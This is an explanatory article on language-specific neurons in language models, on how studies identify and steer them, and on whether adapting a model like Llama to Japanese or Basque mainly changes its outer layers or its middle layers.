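# Language-specific neurons and what changes inside a language model when it is adapted to a new language

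## What is a language-adapted model, and why does it matter which of its layers changed?

A language-adapted model is a finished, openly released language model that someone has trained further on text in another language. The released model is the base model, and the result is its derivative. Many models that governments, universities and companies present as national or regional began this way. For example, *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a derivative of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super that adds Welsh, which the base model does not list among its seven supported languages. The report uses "sovereign" for any model "developed or adapted under national oversight".

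An adapted model usually keeps the internal layout of its base, so researchers can compare the two layer by layer. A common expectation is that they differ mostly near the input and the output, and that the middle layers change little. One could then argue that a country that adapts a foreign model will get one that writes the country's language but keeps the original model's values. That argument has several steps that may not hold, and checking them requires knowing what a layer does.

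### How a language model computes its next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single byte, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is often one token. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Japanese character for "cat" (猫) takes three tokens in Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and that each is a raw byte with no meaning of its own.

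Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the list has 5,120 entries. The embedding is the starting value of a running state that passes through a stack of layers, 40 in this model. Each layer computes something from the state and adds the result to it, so the final state is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers added.

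A layer makes two such additions. The first comes from attention, which compares the current position in the text with the earlier ones and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. Only through attention can one word affect the processing of another. The second addition comes from the feed-forward part, which works on each position separately and contains the neurons. A neuron multiplies every number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the products, and puts the total through a fixed function σ that lets large positive totals through and holds negative ones at or near zero:

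activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a learned constant. (Llama models multiply the result by another weighted sum before using it, which doesn't change the number of neurons.) Another set of weights turns all the activations back into a list as long as the state, and the layer adds that list to the state.

In *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?*, a conference paper in Basque on language-specific neurons, Sarasua and Saralegi (2025) count 14,336 neurons in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or 458,752 in all. They also explain that neuron research covers only the feed-forward parts because attention has no activation function, so there is no "on" or "off" to record. The feed-forward parts hold over 70% of the parameters in the Llama 3.1 models, which leaves a sizeable remainder outside any count of neurons.

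The output matrix comes after the last layer. It scores every token in the vocabulary by how well the final state matches that token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Because the state has the same length at every depth, researchers can also apply the output matrix at an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest there, a technique called the logit lens.

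Pretraining sets all the weights. A program feeds the model text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

### Continued pretraining, and two pairs of models

Continued pretraining uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on new text and starting from the base model's weights instead of random ones. It can change the weights in every layer unless the builders freeze some of them.

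Two base models and their derivatives recur in the research. Fujii and colleagues, at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, made the Japanese model Swallow from Llama 2, in three sizes. Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, made the Basque model Llama-eus-8B from Llama 3.1 8B. Both teams let all the weights change, and both mixed some English into the new text to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites the weights that support them. The table draws on both teams' papers. Its information about the base models' training text comes from Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, and from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The test scores can't be compared across columns because they come from different benchmarks.

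| | Llama 2 13B to Swallow 13B | Llama 3.1 8B to Llama-eus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text behind the base model | about 2 trillion tokens, 89.7% English and 0.1% Japanese | about 15 trillion tokens |
| Text for the adaptation | about 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English | 1.5 billion Basque and 0.3 billion English tokens, four passes |
| Layers | 40 | 32 |
| Average score in the new language | 39.6 before, 46.3 after | 48.75 before, 61.22 after |
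| Average score in English | 54.0 before, 49.2 after | 78.32 before, 76.36 after |

One reason to adapt a model instead of training one from scratch is that it takes far less computing. Meta reports 1.46 million hours on H100 chips for Llama 3.1 8B, while Corral and colleagues report 836 hours on the older A100 for all their models together. Small languages also don't have enough text to train a model from scratch. The Basque corpus was the largest clean, freely licensed collection available in October 2024, and it is about one ten-thousandth the size of Llama 3's training data. Adaptation also worked well for Japanese, which has far more text. Swallow's averages were 8.4 to 17.4 points above those of three Japanese models that were not built on a foreign one, though those were fairly small models from 2023. Later Swallow versions were adapted from Llama 3 and GPT-OSS, according to *Suppressing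 Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026).

Builders also want to keep what the base model can already do. Corral and colleagues intend the new training to supply Basque grammar and vocabulary, while reasoning and world knowledge carry over from what Llama 3.1 learned in English. Their tests suggest that much of an adapted model's performance on Basque benchmarks comes from Meta's original training. Before any Basque training, Llama 2 7B averaged 32.81 on these benchmarks and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.75. Choosing the newer base therefore raised the average by about 16 points, and the Basque training added another 12.5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 65.97 without any adaptation, higher than every adapted model in the comparison.

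### The outer-layer hypothesis and the question of ownership

For builders who want to add a language and keep a model's other abilities, it would be convenient if the two depended on different layers, and there is some reason to think they do. Early layers have to turn the tokens of a particular language into something the rest of the model can use, and late layers have to turn the result back into tokens of a particular language. In between, the content could take a form common to all languages, an idea known as the semantic hub. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (Ahuja and Blevins, 2026) summarises earlier research in roughly these terms. If this is right, a model could learn a new language by changing only its early and late layers. The outer-layer hypothesis is that adaptation in fact changes mainly these layers and leaves the middle much as it was in the base model.

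Some developers already choose which layers to train. *Enemray* (2026), a project for Hassaniya, the Arabic of Mauritania, limits continued pretraining to the first ten and last two of 42 layers, so the other 30 keep their original weights at that stage. Later training on example tasks adapts every layer, so the finished model does not have an untouched middle. Researchers also don't agree on where the middle layers begin and end. Ahuja and Blevins divide a 34-layer model into 9 early, 19 middle and 6 late layers, a larger late section than *Enemray*'s final two.

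Developers may consider it good engineering to adapt an existing model, but a government may see it as dependence on a foreign one. This concern has grown because, as the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (2026) observes, the strongest open models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories, whereas Swallow and Llama-eus-8B started from American models. Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that a fine-tuned model inherits its vocabulary, knowledge, cultural defaults, memorised data and licence from its base. Câmara founded a company that develops its own language models, and declares the conflict of interest. The paper's own measurements of inheritance cover only the cost of foreign vocabularies. For knowledge and culture it relies on earlier studies, and those on knowledge concern fine-tuning, which involves far less training than Swallow's 100 billion tokens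 of Japanese. Swallow fits the argument badly on both vocabulary and knowledge. Its builders added 11,176 entries to the vocabulary, and the 7-billion-parameter version's score on one set of Japanese factual questions rose from 34.1 to 59.7.

*Thomson* (2026), a report in favour of building sovereign models by further training, takes the opposite view. It gives the opinion that after a few generations, each trained from the last, the original open model becomes "of little relevance". Whether this is right depends on what each round of training changes, which research on layers investigates.

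Governments disagree about what makes a model a country's own. South Korea's science ministry, which runs a contest for a national model, requires training from newly initialised weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, one of five teams, for using an unmodified encoder (a component that converts images or sound into the model's internal form) from Alibaba's Qwen, as The Asia Business Daily reported. Swallow and Llama-eus-8B would both fail that test. India seems more likely to accept them, since a foreign model retrained on Indian languages and data can count as sovereign there, according to ZDNet Korea's *해외선 '통제'가 핵심* ("Abroad, control is the core", 2026). *Sovereign AI* (2025) helps explain the disagreement, since it lists control over the model and the embedding of local values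 as separate pillars of sovereignty. The Korean rule is about where the weights came from. The outer-layer hypothesis matters mainly to people who care about the values, because it suggests how foreign values could survive any amount of training on local text.

### Three claims that need not stand together

The argument that an adapted model keeps foreign values because adaptation changes mainly its outer layers depends on three claims that are easy to conflate. The first is that the neurons that respond mostly to a single language sit in the outer layers. The second is that adapting a model changes mainly those layers. The third is that the unchanged middle layers carry the model's values, meaning measurable tendencies in its answers to moral, political and social questions.

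The claim about where language-specific neurons sit has decent support, at least for late layers. Sarasua and Saralegi scored neurons with LAPE, a measure that is low when a neuron fires for few languages. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama-eus-8B, they found few language-specific neurons in the inner layers, a rise from layer 16, and a peak around layer 29 of 32. But knowing where these neurons are in a given model isn't enough to predict which weights training will change, because training changes whichever weights improve the predictions.

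*Adapting Where It Matters* (2026) reports that language-specific information in a speech-recognition model was strong in the early and late layers and weak in the middle, consistent with the location claim. But full fine-tuning on Turkish and on Mandarin erased this pattern and pushed language-specific information into the middle layers, while the error rate on English words rose from 11% to over 93%. This was an extreme case of forgetting. Ahuja and Blevins found a milder effect in a text model, Google's gemma-3-4b, after continued pretraining on 32 languages. When they restored the base model's weights in layers 10 to 15 and left the rest as adapted, accuracy on a reading-comprehension test rose by 5.9 points. Restoring unchanged weights would have had no effect, so training had altered the middle layers enough to affect accuracy, although this does not show that it altered them more than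 the early and late layers.

There may even be good reason to change the middle layers. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) examined what adapters (small sets of added weights) trained on mathematics in English lacked for other languages. Adapting the early layers supplied part of what was missing, and adapting the middle layers supplied another part, which the paper identifies as the ability to combine meanings. The final layers mattered less.

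Even if the change claim were true and adaptation left the middle layers untouched, the values claim could still be false. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2, in Japanese, in which month the school year starts in Japan. Under the logit lens, its middle layers favoured September, the American answer, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. The middle layers therefore don't always favour the answer the model gives, and adaptation that changed only the late layers of such a model could still change its answers. This example is a single question about a fact, and moral judgments may take shape in other layers. An unchanged layer's contribution may also change, because it depends on the state that reaches the layer, which will be different if the early layers have changed.

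It is also possible that values are spread across many layers. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) trained models on different kinds of material while allowing only some layers to change. Training the early layers alone taught a model the meaning of a new word almost as well as training the whole model, but behavioural policy was "distributed" over the depth of the network. If moral and political tendencies resemble the behaviour in that experiment, which is an assumption, no single band of layers carries them.

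Even so, a derivative could keep its base model's values after its middle layers changed. If values are spread thinly over all the layers, they could survive adaptation, provided the new training moved each layer only a little or in directions unrelated to values. A map of the changed layers cannot rule this out, so someone has to ask both models the same moral and political questions and compare the answers.

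## How are language-specific neurons found, and do they control a model's language?

Whether language-specific neurons sit in the outer layers depends on which neurons count as language-specific. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced a score called LAPE (language activation probability entropy) in *Language-Specific Neurons*, and most later studies either use or criticise it. LAPE reflects only when a neuron fires, not how the rest of the model uses its output, and much of the later disagreement comes from this omission.

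### How LAPE scores a neuron

Tang and colleagues ran several base models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages, using 100 million tokens per language. They counted a neuron as active on a token if its activation was above zero. A neuron's firing rate for a language is the share of that language's tokens on which it is active.

Suppose a neuron fires on 40% of French tokens, 5% of Spanish tokens, 5% of English tokens and no Chinese tokens. The four rates add up to 0.50. Dividing each by this total gives 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to one and so form a probability distribution over the languages. The entropy of the distribution measures how evenly the neuron's firing is spread:

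LAPE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

Here the p's are the normalised rates, and a rate of zero adds nothing. The 0.8 contributes about 0.18 and each 0.1 about 0.23, so the neuron scores about 0.64 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Scores can range from 0, for a neuron that fires for only one language, to ln 4, or about 1.39, for one that fires equally often in all four.

Normalisation removes information about how often the neuron fires. Rates of 0.004, 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0 would also give an entropy of 0.64, although such a neuron fires on less than 1% of the text in every language. Tang and colleagues therefore add an activity threshold, which requires the firing rate for at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 the threshold was 0.515, so the example neuron would fail despite its low entropy.

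They then keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and assign each to every language for which its firing rate is above the threshold. In Llama 2 70B this gives about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million. The total follows from the choice of 1%, so it doesn't show how much of the model is devoted to particular languages.

Many of these neurons belong to more than one language. The totals for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, which is an average of 1.5 languages per neuron, and Chinese and Japanese share roughly a quarter of theirs. English has only 836 neurons, while each of the other six has around 5,000 or 6,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dominant language of the training text needs fewer neurons of its own. The low English count may also be an effect of the score, because a neuron that fires on English and on most other languages has high entropy and can't qualify,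 however much the model depends on it for English.

### Switching the neurons off

To test whether these neurons matter, Tang and colleagues set their activations to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama 2 7B, switching off one language's neurons mainly raised perplexity in that language, and the same pattern appeared in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. When they selected a larger share of neurons, going from 1% towards 10%, switching off the French neurons harmed the model's French most and its Spanish second most.

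LAPE separated the languages more cleanly than the alternatives tested. One alternative used changes in the weights instead of neuron firing. The model was trained on 52,000 instructions in one language at a time, and the method selected weights that changed little for one or two languages and a lot for the rest. Setting those weights to zero produced no clear language-specific damage. This leaves open the question that matters for adaptation, whether a language depends on the weights that change most when a model is trained in it.

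The effects were less tidy when the model had to write. GPT-4 graded Llama 2 70B's answers to open questions from 1 to 10, with these results for five of the languages:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 2.31 |
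| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

Each language got its lowest grade when its own neurons were switched off, and switching off random neurons made little difference. But the French grade fell almost as much when the Spanish neurons were off as when the French ones were. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish grade by 1.02 points and the French grade by 1.00, slightly more than the 0.96 drop for Vietnamese. These neurons clearly help the model with language, but many of them are shared by several languages.

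When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest, Llama 2 70B normally answers in Simplified Chinese. With the neurons for that language turned off, it still described a proud climber on the summit, but in Traditional characters mixed with English phrases. The content was preserved better than the form, as one would expect if these neurons mostly handle the surface form of a language. This is only one example, however, and the fall in grades doesn't show how much of the decline came from content and how much from form.

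The language-specific neurons in Llama 2 70B were concentrated near the first and last of its 80 layers. The second layer held nearly 7,000, counting a neuron once for each language it serves. Layers 5 to 47 held roughly 100 each, and the last four held more than 1,000 each. This U-shaped distribution is one source of the idea that language-specific processing happens in the outer layers.

### Other ways of finding them

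Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for neurons that are active for one language and inactive for the others. Fixing those neurons at their median activation for a language could shift the model's output into that language. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, searched both the attention and feed-forward parts of the model. Switching off the units they found reduced performance in the corresponding language, and fine-tuning those units on a small amount of text improved it. This account of both methods comes from *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), which also reports that both groups, like Tang and colleagues, found language-specific units in early and late layers.

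The U shape appeared with three methods, so it is less likely to be an artifact of LAPE. Zhao and colleagues' method also scores attention, which LAPE cannot do. But all three studies date from 2024, and later models have shown a different profile.

Some researchers doubt that single neurons are the right unit to study. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, known as superposition, so switching it off to target one language may also remove something else. Researchers try to avoid this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite the model's internal state as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally has one meaning.

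Gurgurov and colleagues summarise three such studies from 2025. Deng and colleagues found features tied to particular languages, and removing them lowered performance in those languages. Chou and colleagues reported that changing a single feature could switch the output language with high accuracy while mostly preserving the meaning, especially in middle-to-late layers. Andrylie and colleagues applied the LAPE score to features instead of neurons and found language-specific features in the same layers. If changing one feature can do what otherwise requires changing hundreds of neurons, a model may represent its output language compactly, as a direction that spans many neurons.

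### Pushing a model into another language

Switching neurons off shows whether a model depends on them, but testing whether they control its output language requires increasing their activations and checking whether the language changes accordingly.

Llama 2 70B often replied in English to questions in other languages, and Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by activating the neurons specific to the question's language. At first, only 40% of the model's answers to Indonesian questions were in Indonesian. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation for Indonesian text increased this to 99%. The same method increased the share for French from 73% to 90%. GPT-4 graded the content of the answers slightly higher than before in five languages and slightly lower in Vietnamese. In another trial, the researchers asked a question in Spanish, switched off the Spanish neurons and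 increased the activation of the Chinese ones. The model gave a fluent Chinese answer about time management, although its first word was the English "Time".

Making a model answer in Indonesian takes only a small change if it should already be answering in Indonesian. Gurgurov and colleagues ran a harder test with 21 languages. They translated six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", into each language and tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in each of the other 20, without instructing it to. They set the activations of the neurons for the question's language to zero and added to each target-language neuron its average activation for that language. An automatic classifier identified the language of each answer.

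Adding to the neurons' activations worked in 42% of cases with 1% of neurons selected, and in 55% with 5% selected. Replacing the activations with fixed values, as Tang and colleagues had done, worked in only 43% of cases even with 5% selected, probably because replacing an activation removes what the neuron was already contributing, while adding to it keeps some of this. Adding worked best for languages such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, and worse for those that probably had little text in the training data. So the neurons causally influence the output language, but even with 5% selected, their influence wasn't enough in nearly half of the cases.

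English was particularly hard to remove. Gurgurov and colleagues asked the model 70 English questions while suppressing the neurons of one major language after another. With its English neurons suppressed, Llama 3.1 answered a few questions in Spanish, French or Russian. As they suppressed more languages, answers in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese appeared, but some English answers persisted. Setting the neurons to zero did not produce these effects. The researchers had to set them to −1, and in Mistral Nemo to −2.5, so the neurons pushed against a language instead of merely ceasing to support it. The persistence of English fits the suspicion that LAPE misses most of what a model uses for English. Even with 5% of all neurons selected, LAPE found only 151 for English in Llama 3.1.

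Amplifying a language's neurons can also improve results on ordinary tasks, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Gurgurov and colleagues report gains of up to 10% in translation, and gains or no change for most language pairs on their other tasks. Mondal and colleagues earlier found little benefit from similar changes in *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025). Gurgurov's team attributes the difference partly to its gentler way of changing activations.

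Results in Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers amplified the neurons of almost any language, although Urdu was not among the 21 languages for which they had identified neurons. The researchers suggest that some neurons serve several functions. Another possibility is that amplification made the model more likely to answer in the expected form. Before any change, Llama 3.1 scored 13% in Urdu on a task with three possible answers, where guessing gets a third right. A score that low suggests that many of its responses weren't valid answers, so anything that made it answer in the expected form would have helped.

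The most detailed search for a controlling neuron is by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that sparse autoencoders are often unnecessary, because a circuit (a small set of connected units that accounts for a behaviour) can be just as small when its units are ordinary neurons. To find a circuit, they estimate each neuron's contribution to the model's output by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the output would change with that activation. They compute this rate in a simplified copy of the model that replaces nonlinear steps with linear approximations.

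In one test, they asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the opposite of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons whose contributions separated the prompts in one language from the rest. One final-layer neuron supplied about 9% of the output score on Arabic prompts and almost nothing on others. Tens of other neurons tracked the meaning of the word or the scale it belonged to, such as temperature. The language neurons were spread throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers.

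None of them controlled the output language by itself, although Arora and colleagues found a single neuron in the same model that could change the answer in a task about state capitals from the capital to the name of the state in most examples. Language seems to be distributed across more neurons. The language test was small, with six prompts per language and a one-word answer to each, so it can't rule out a controlling neuron elsewhere. It also doesn't contradict the single-feature result of Chou and colleagues, since one feature can draw on many neurons.

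### Firing is not the same as being needed

A neuron may fire on Vietnamese text without contributing anything the model needs for Vietnamese. For example, it may respond to a frequent accent mark, but later layers don't use its output. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) criticizes LAPE on this basis. It defines a set of neurons as specific to a language if disabling them harms the model's performance in that language more than in others.

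They choose neurons by relevance, an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to the output. The calculation starts from the model's output score and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it so that the total stays constant. Adding up a neuron's shares over all the tokens in a text gives one relevance value per text, and many texts in one language give a distribution of values.

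Le and Li then compute the kurtosis of each distribution:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance on a text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R. Kurtosis is high when a neuron contributes about the same amount on most texts and a very different amount on a few. Le and Li select neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others. This choice is debatable because a neuron that contributed strongly and steadily to every Vietnamese text would have low kurtosis and be missed. They acknowledge that other statistics might work as well, and use the selection only to find candidates for the test that follows.

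In that test they masked the candidates in Llama 2 7B, setting their outputs to zero, and compared the result with masking equal numbers of LAPE neurons and of random neurons. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and summarized each result with a score they devised, LangSpec-F1, which is the harmonic mean of two numbers. Masking CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3%. That drop of 14.9 points is 40% of the original accuracy, so the first number is 0.40. The largest drop in another language was 10.6 points, in English. Vietnamese accounts for 14.9 of the combined 25.5 points, so the second number is 0.58. The resulting LangSpec-F1 is 0.47.

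The table shows accuracy in the language whose neurons Le and Li masked, with LangSpec-F1 in brackets:

| Language | Before masking | LAPE neurons | CRANE neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8% | 45.8% (0.00) | 34.8% (0.33) | 42.5% (0.13) |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 34.1% (0.03) | 33.1% (0.08) | 31.7% (0.15) |
| Vietnamese | 37.2% | 38.3% (0.00) | 22.3% (0.47) | 36.0% (0.06) |

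Masking the LAPE neurons had almost no effect, less than masking random ones. This strongly supports the view that firing is a poor guide to importance, at least on these tests. CRANE's results are more mixed than Le and Li suggest when they write that it beat both alternatives in every setting. For Chinese, masking random neurons did more damage and got the higher score. Masking CRANE's "Chinese" neurons also lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8 points and the English score by 2.1, but the Chinese score by only 1.6, so by Le and Li's definition these neurons were not specific to Chinese.

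The tests were also not well suited to the question. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%, and the model started less than ten points above that in Chinese, which left little ability to remove. Choosing a letter doesn't require a model to write Chinese or Vietnamese, so neurons that mainly help to produce words in those languages might make no difference. Tang and colleagues measured prediction and writing, where such neurons would matter.

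This can't fully explain the conflict, because Le and Li also graded written answers. Masking the LAPE neurons in Llama 2 7B slightly raised the grades for Vietnamese and Chinese, but those grades had little room to fall, since they started at 1.9 and 2.4 on a scale that begins at 1. The chat version of the model started at 7.0 in Vietnamese, and masking the same neurons raised this to 7.3. Tang and colleagues had found clear damage to writing in the much larger 70B model. Nobody in this exchange has compared the two methods on the same large model with the same measure of writing.

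The chat model test also shows whether neurons keep their function after further training, because Le and Li identified the neurons in the base model and masked the same ones in the chat model. The Vietnamese neurons largely kept theirs. Masking them lowered accuracy from 40.7% to 28.7%, with a LangSpec-F1 of 0.43, close to the base model's 0.47. The English neurons lost much of their effect, with masking lowering accuracy by 3 points compared with 11 in the base model. Masking the Chinese neurons, which had never been very specific, made almost no difference. Further training can therefore leave some neurons with their old function while others lose it, although this was chat training rather than continued pretraining in a new language.

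The grades for written answers are another reason not to take the labels too literally, because the "English" neurons also mattered for Vietnamese. Masking them in the chat model lowered the English grade from 8.0 to 5.9 and the Vietnamese grade from 7.0 to 3.2. The model may do part of its work on Vietnamese with neurons that it also uses for English, or Vietnamese may be easier to damage because the model knows it less well.

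### How much the map depends on the method

Counts of language-specific neurons are sensitive to the selection rule. Gurgurov and colleagues repeated their count in Llama 3.1 8B while keeping different shares of the lowest-scoring neurons:

| Language | Lowest 1% | Lowest 3% | Lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 3,723 | 5,687 |
| Chinese | 681 | 1,564 | 2,286 |
| Maltese | 617 | 2,687 | 5,043 |
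| Korean | 556 | 1,054 | 1,484 |
| Danish | 431 | 1,771 | 3,344 |
| French | 269 | 988 | 1,786 |
| English | 61 | 116 | 151 |

Korean has more language-specific neurons than Danish at a 1% threshold but fewer than half as many at 5%, where it ranks below every language except English. Any comparison of these counts between languages should therefore include the threshold.

This also weakens Gurgurov and colleagues' conclusion that languages in non-Latin scripts have more specialised neurons. They also report that these languages share fewer of those neurons with languages in Latin script, which is plausible because different characters mean different tokens. At 1%, the counts are higher for Tibetan, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, but Russian and Arabic have fewer specialised neurons than Maltese, Turkish or Danish. At 5%, Maltese has more than twice as many as Chinese. The amount of training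 text may also matter, because Tibetan and Maltese have the highest counts at 5% and are probably both rare in Llama's training data.

A neuron's score depends on which languages a study includes, so two studies of the same model can disagree about a neuron only because one left out a neighbouring language. Suppose a neuron fires equally often on Danish, Swedish and Norwegian and never on any other language. If a study includes only Danish of the three, the neuron's entropy is 0 and it looks perfectly specific. If the study includes all three, its entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, and it may miss the cut. Such overlap isn't rare. In Llama 3.1, Danish and Swedish share 290 neurons, more than two-thirds of each language's set at 1%.

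The distribution of language-specific neurons across layers also varies, mostly between models. Tang and colleagues report that these neurons are concentrated in the first and last layers, but their counts for BLOOM, a model with a more balanced mix of languages than Llama 2, show no early peak. BLOOM's first ten layers contain almost no language-specific neurons, and the last three of its 30 layers hold nearly three-quarters of them. Gurgurov and colleagues found the same late concentration in all four of their models. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with only small rises in the early layers.

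*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) also finds language-selective neurons mainly in the final layers of instruction-tuned models, and suggests that instruction tuning leads models to handle input languages in a shared representation. That can't be the whole explanation, because BLOOM and two of Gurgurov and colleagues' models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, had no instruction tuning. Gurgurov and colleagues suspect differences in architecture or training data, but haven't tested either.

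The evidence for the outer-layer hypothesis is therefore better for late layers than for early ones. Even the older models with a peak at both ends had more language-specific neurons in the middle than the U shape suggests. For example, Tang and colleagues counted 1,435 neurons for Japanese in Llama 2 13B, the base of the Japanese model Swallow. Of these, 511 are in the first two of the model's 40 layers, 468 (about a third) are in the middle 14, and 382 are in the last 13. Adapting this model to Japanese by training only its first 13 and last 13 layers would have left about a third of the neurons that LAPE assigns to Japanese with their original weights.

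## Do the middle layers represent meaning in the same way for every language?

The outer-layer hypothesis assumes that early layers convert the input into a representation shared across languages, middle layers process it, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. Finding few language-specific neurons in the middle layers would fit this hypothesis but not prove it, because the same neurons could fire for two languages and still represent the same meaning differently in each.

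Good evidence supports a shared representation, although some languages converge on it more fully than others. It is less clear whether the representation is neutral between languages or leans towards English, and this seems to depend on the model's training text.

### What the logit lens showed in Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested the popular belief that language models translate everything into English and work on it there. They gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words at every layer.

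The logit lens computes these probabilities by treating a middle layer's state as if it were the final one:

P(token t) ∝ exp(uₜ · h)

h is the normalised state at the chosen layer, and uₜ is the row of the output matrix for token t. The dot means multiplying h and uₜ entry by entry and adding the products.

In the first 40 of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers, the lens gave nearly equal probability to all 32,000 tokens, so neither "flower" nor its Chinese equivalent, 花, stood out. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, which overtook it only in the last ten layers. The order was the same in the smaller Llama 2 models and in a task where the model had to fill in the missing word in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token's probability rose as early as the English one's.

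However, the lens can only show what the output matrix can express. Suppose the state h is the sum of two parts, a and b, and b is at right angles to every uₜ. Then uₜ · b is zero for every token, so b has no effect on the lens's probabilities, even if later layers use it heavily. No part of Llama 2's state is hidden this completely, but a large part comes close. Wendler and colleagues measured how well the state lines up with the token vectors and found that, through layer 70, the alignment was only about a fifth of that typically found between one token vector and another. So even when the lens showed English, most of the state had little to do with choosing a word. They concluded that the middle layers work with concepts rather than with English itself, but that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

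The vocabulary can also distort the results, because a word that Llama 2 splits into several tokens, like the Japanese for "cat", can't be the most likely next token. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem in Chinese, but only 13% of their Russian words and 43% of their German ones were single tokens. The tuned lens, a more elaborate method that learns a separate conversion for each layer, wouldn't help here, because it is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction and so would hide any intermediate use of English.

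The lens also reveals little about the first half of the model. Language-specific neurons become scarce in Llama 2 70B at layer 5, by Tang and colleagues' count, so the representation may already be largely shared well before layer 41, where the lens first produces a meaningful word. Testing this requires methods that don't use the output matrix.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model places inputs with the same meaning close together in its middle layers, whether they are sentences in different languages, sums, program code or images. It also proposes that if one language dominates the training text, that language's words will lie closest to this shared space. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that one region of the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other sources.

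They tested the first part without the lens. For 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations, they measured the cosine similarity between the states for each pair, then subtracted the average similarity of sentences that didn't match. The states were more alike for translations than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama 2, Llama 3, the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose training text had no dominant language. The test is fairly weak, since a translation only has to be closer than an unrelated sentence.

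They did use the lens for the second part. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text from Wikipedia, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. Baichuan-2's middle layers favoured Chinese even when the text was English. In BLOOM, no language dominated, and the top tokens were mostly meaningless symbols. But BLOOM also represented translations similarly, so a model can have a shared space without a latent language. Since the latent language seems to depend on the training text, an adapted model such as Swallow might have a different latent language from its base model.

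Similar states could still be a by-product of training that later layers don't use. To check, Wu and colleagues subtracted the state for "Bad" from the state for "Good" and added the difference to a middle layer while Llama 3 was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. This made the continuations more positive, and subtracting the difference instead made them more negative. The English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, with little loss of fluency.

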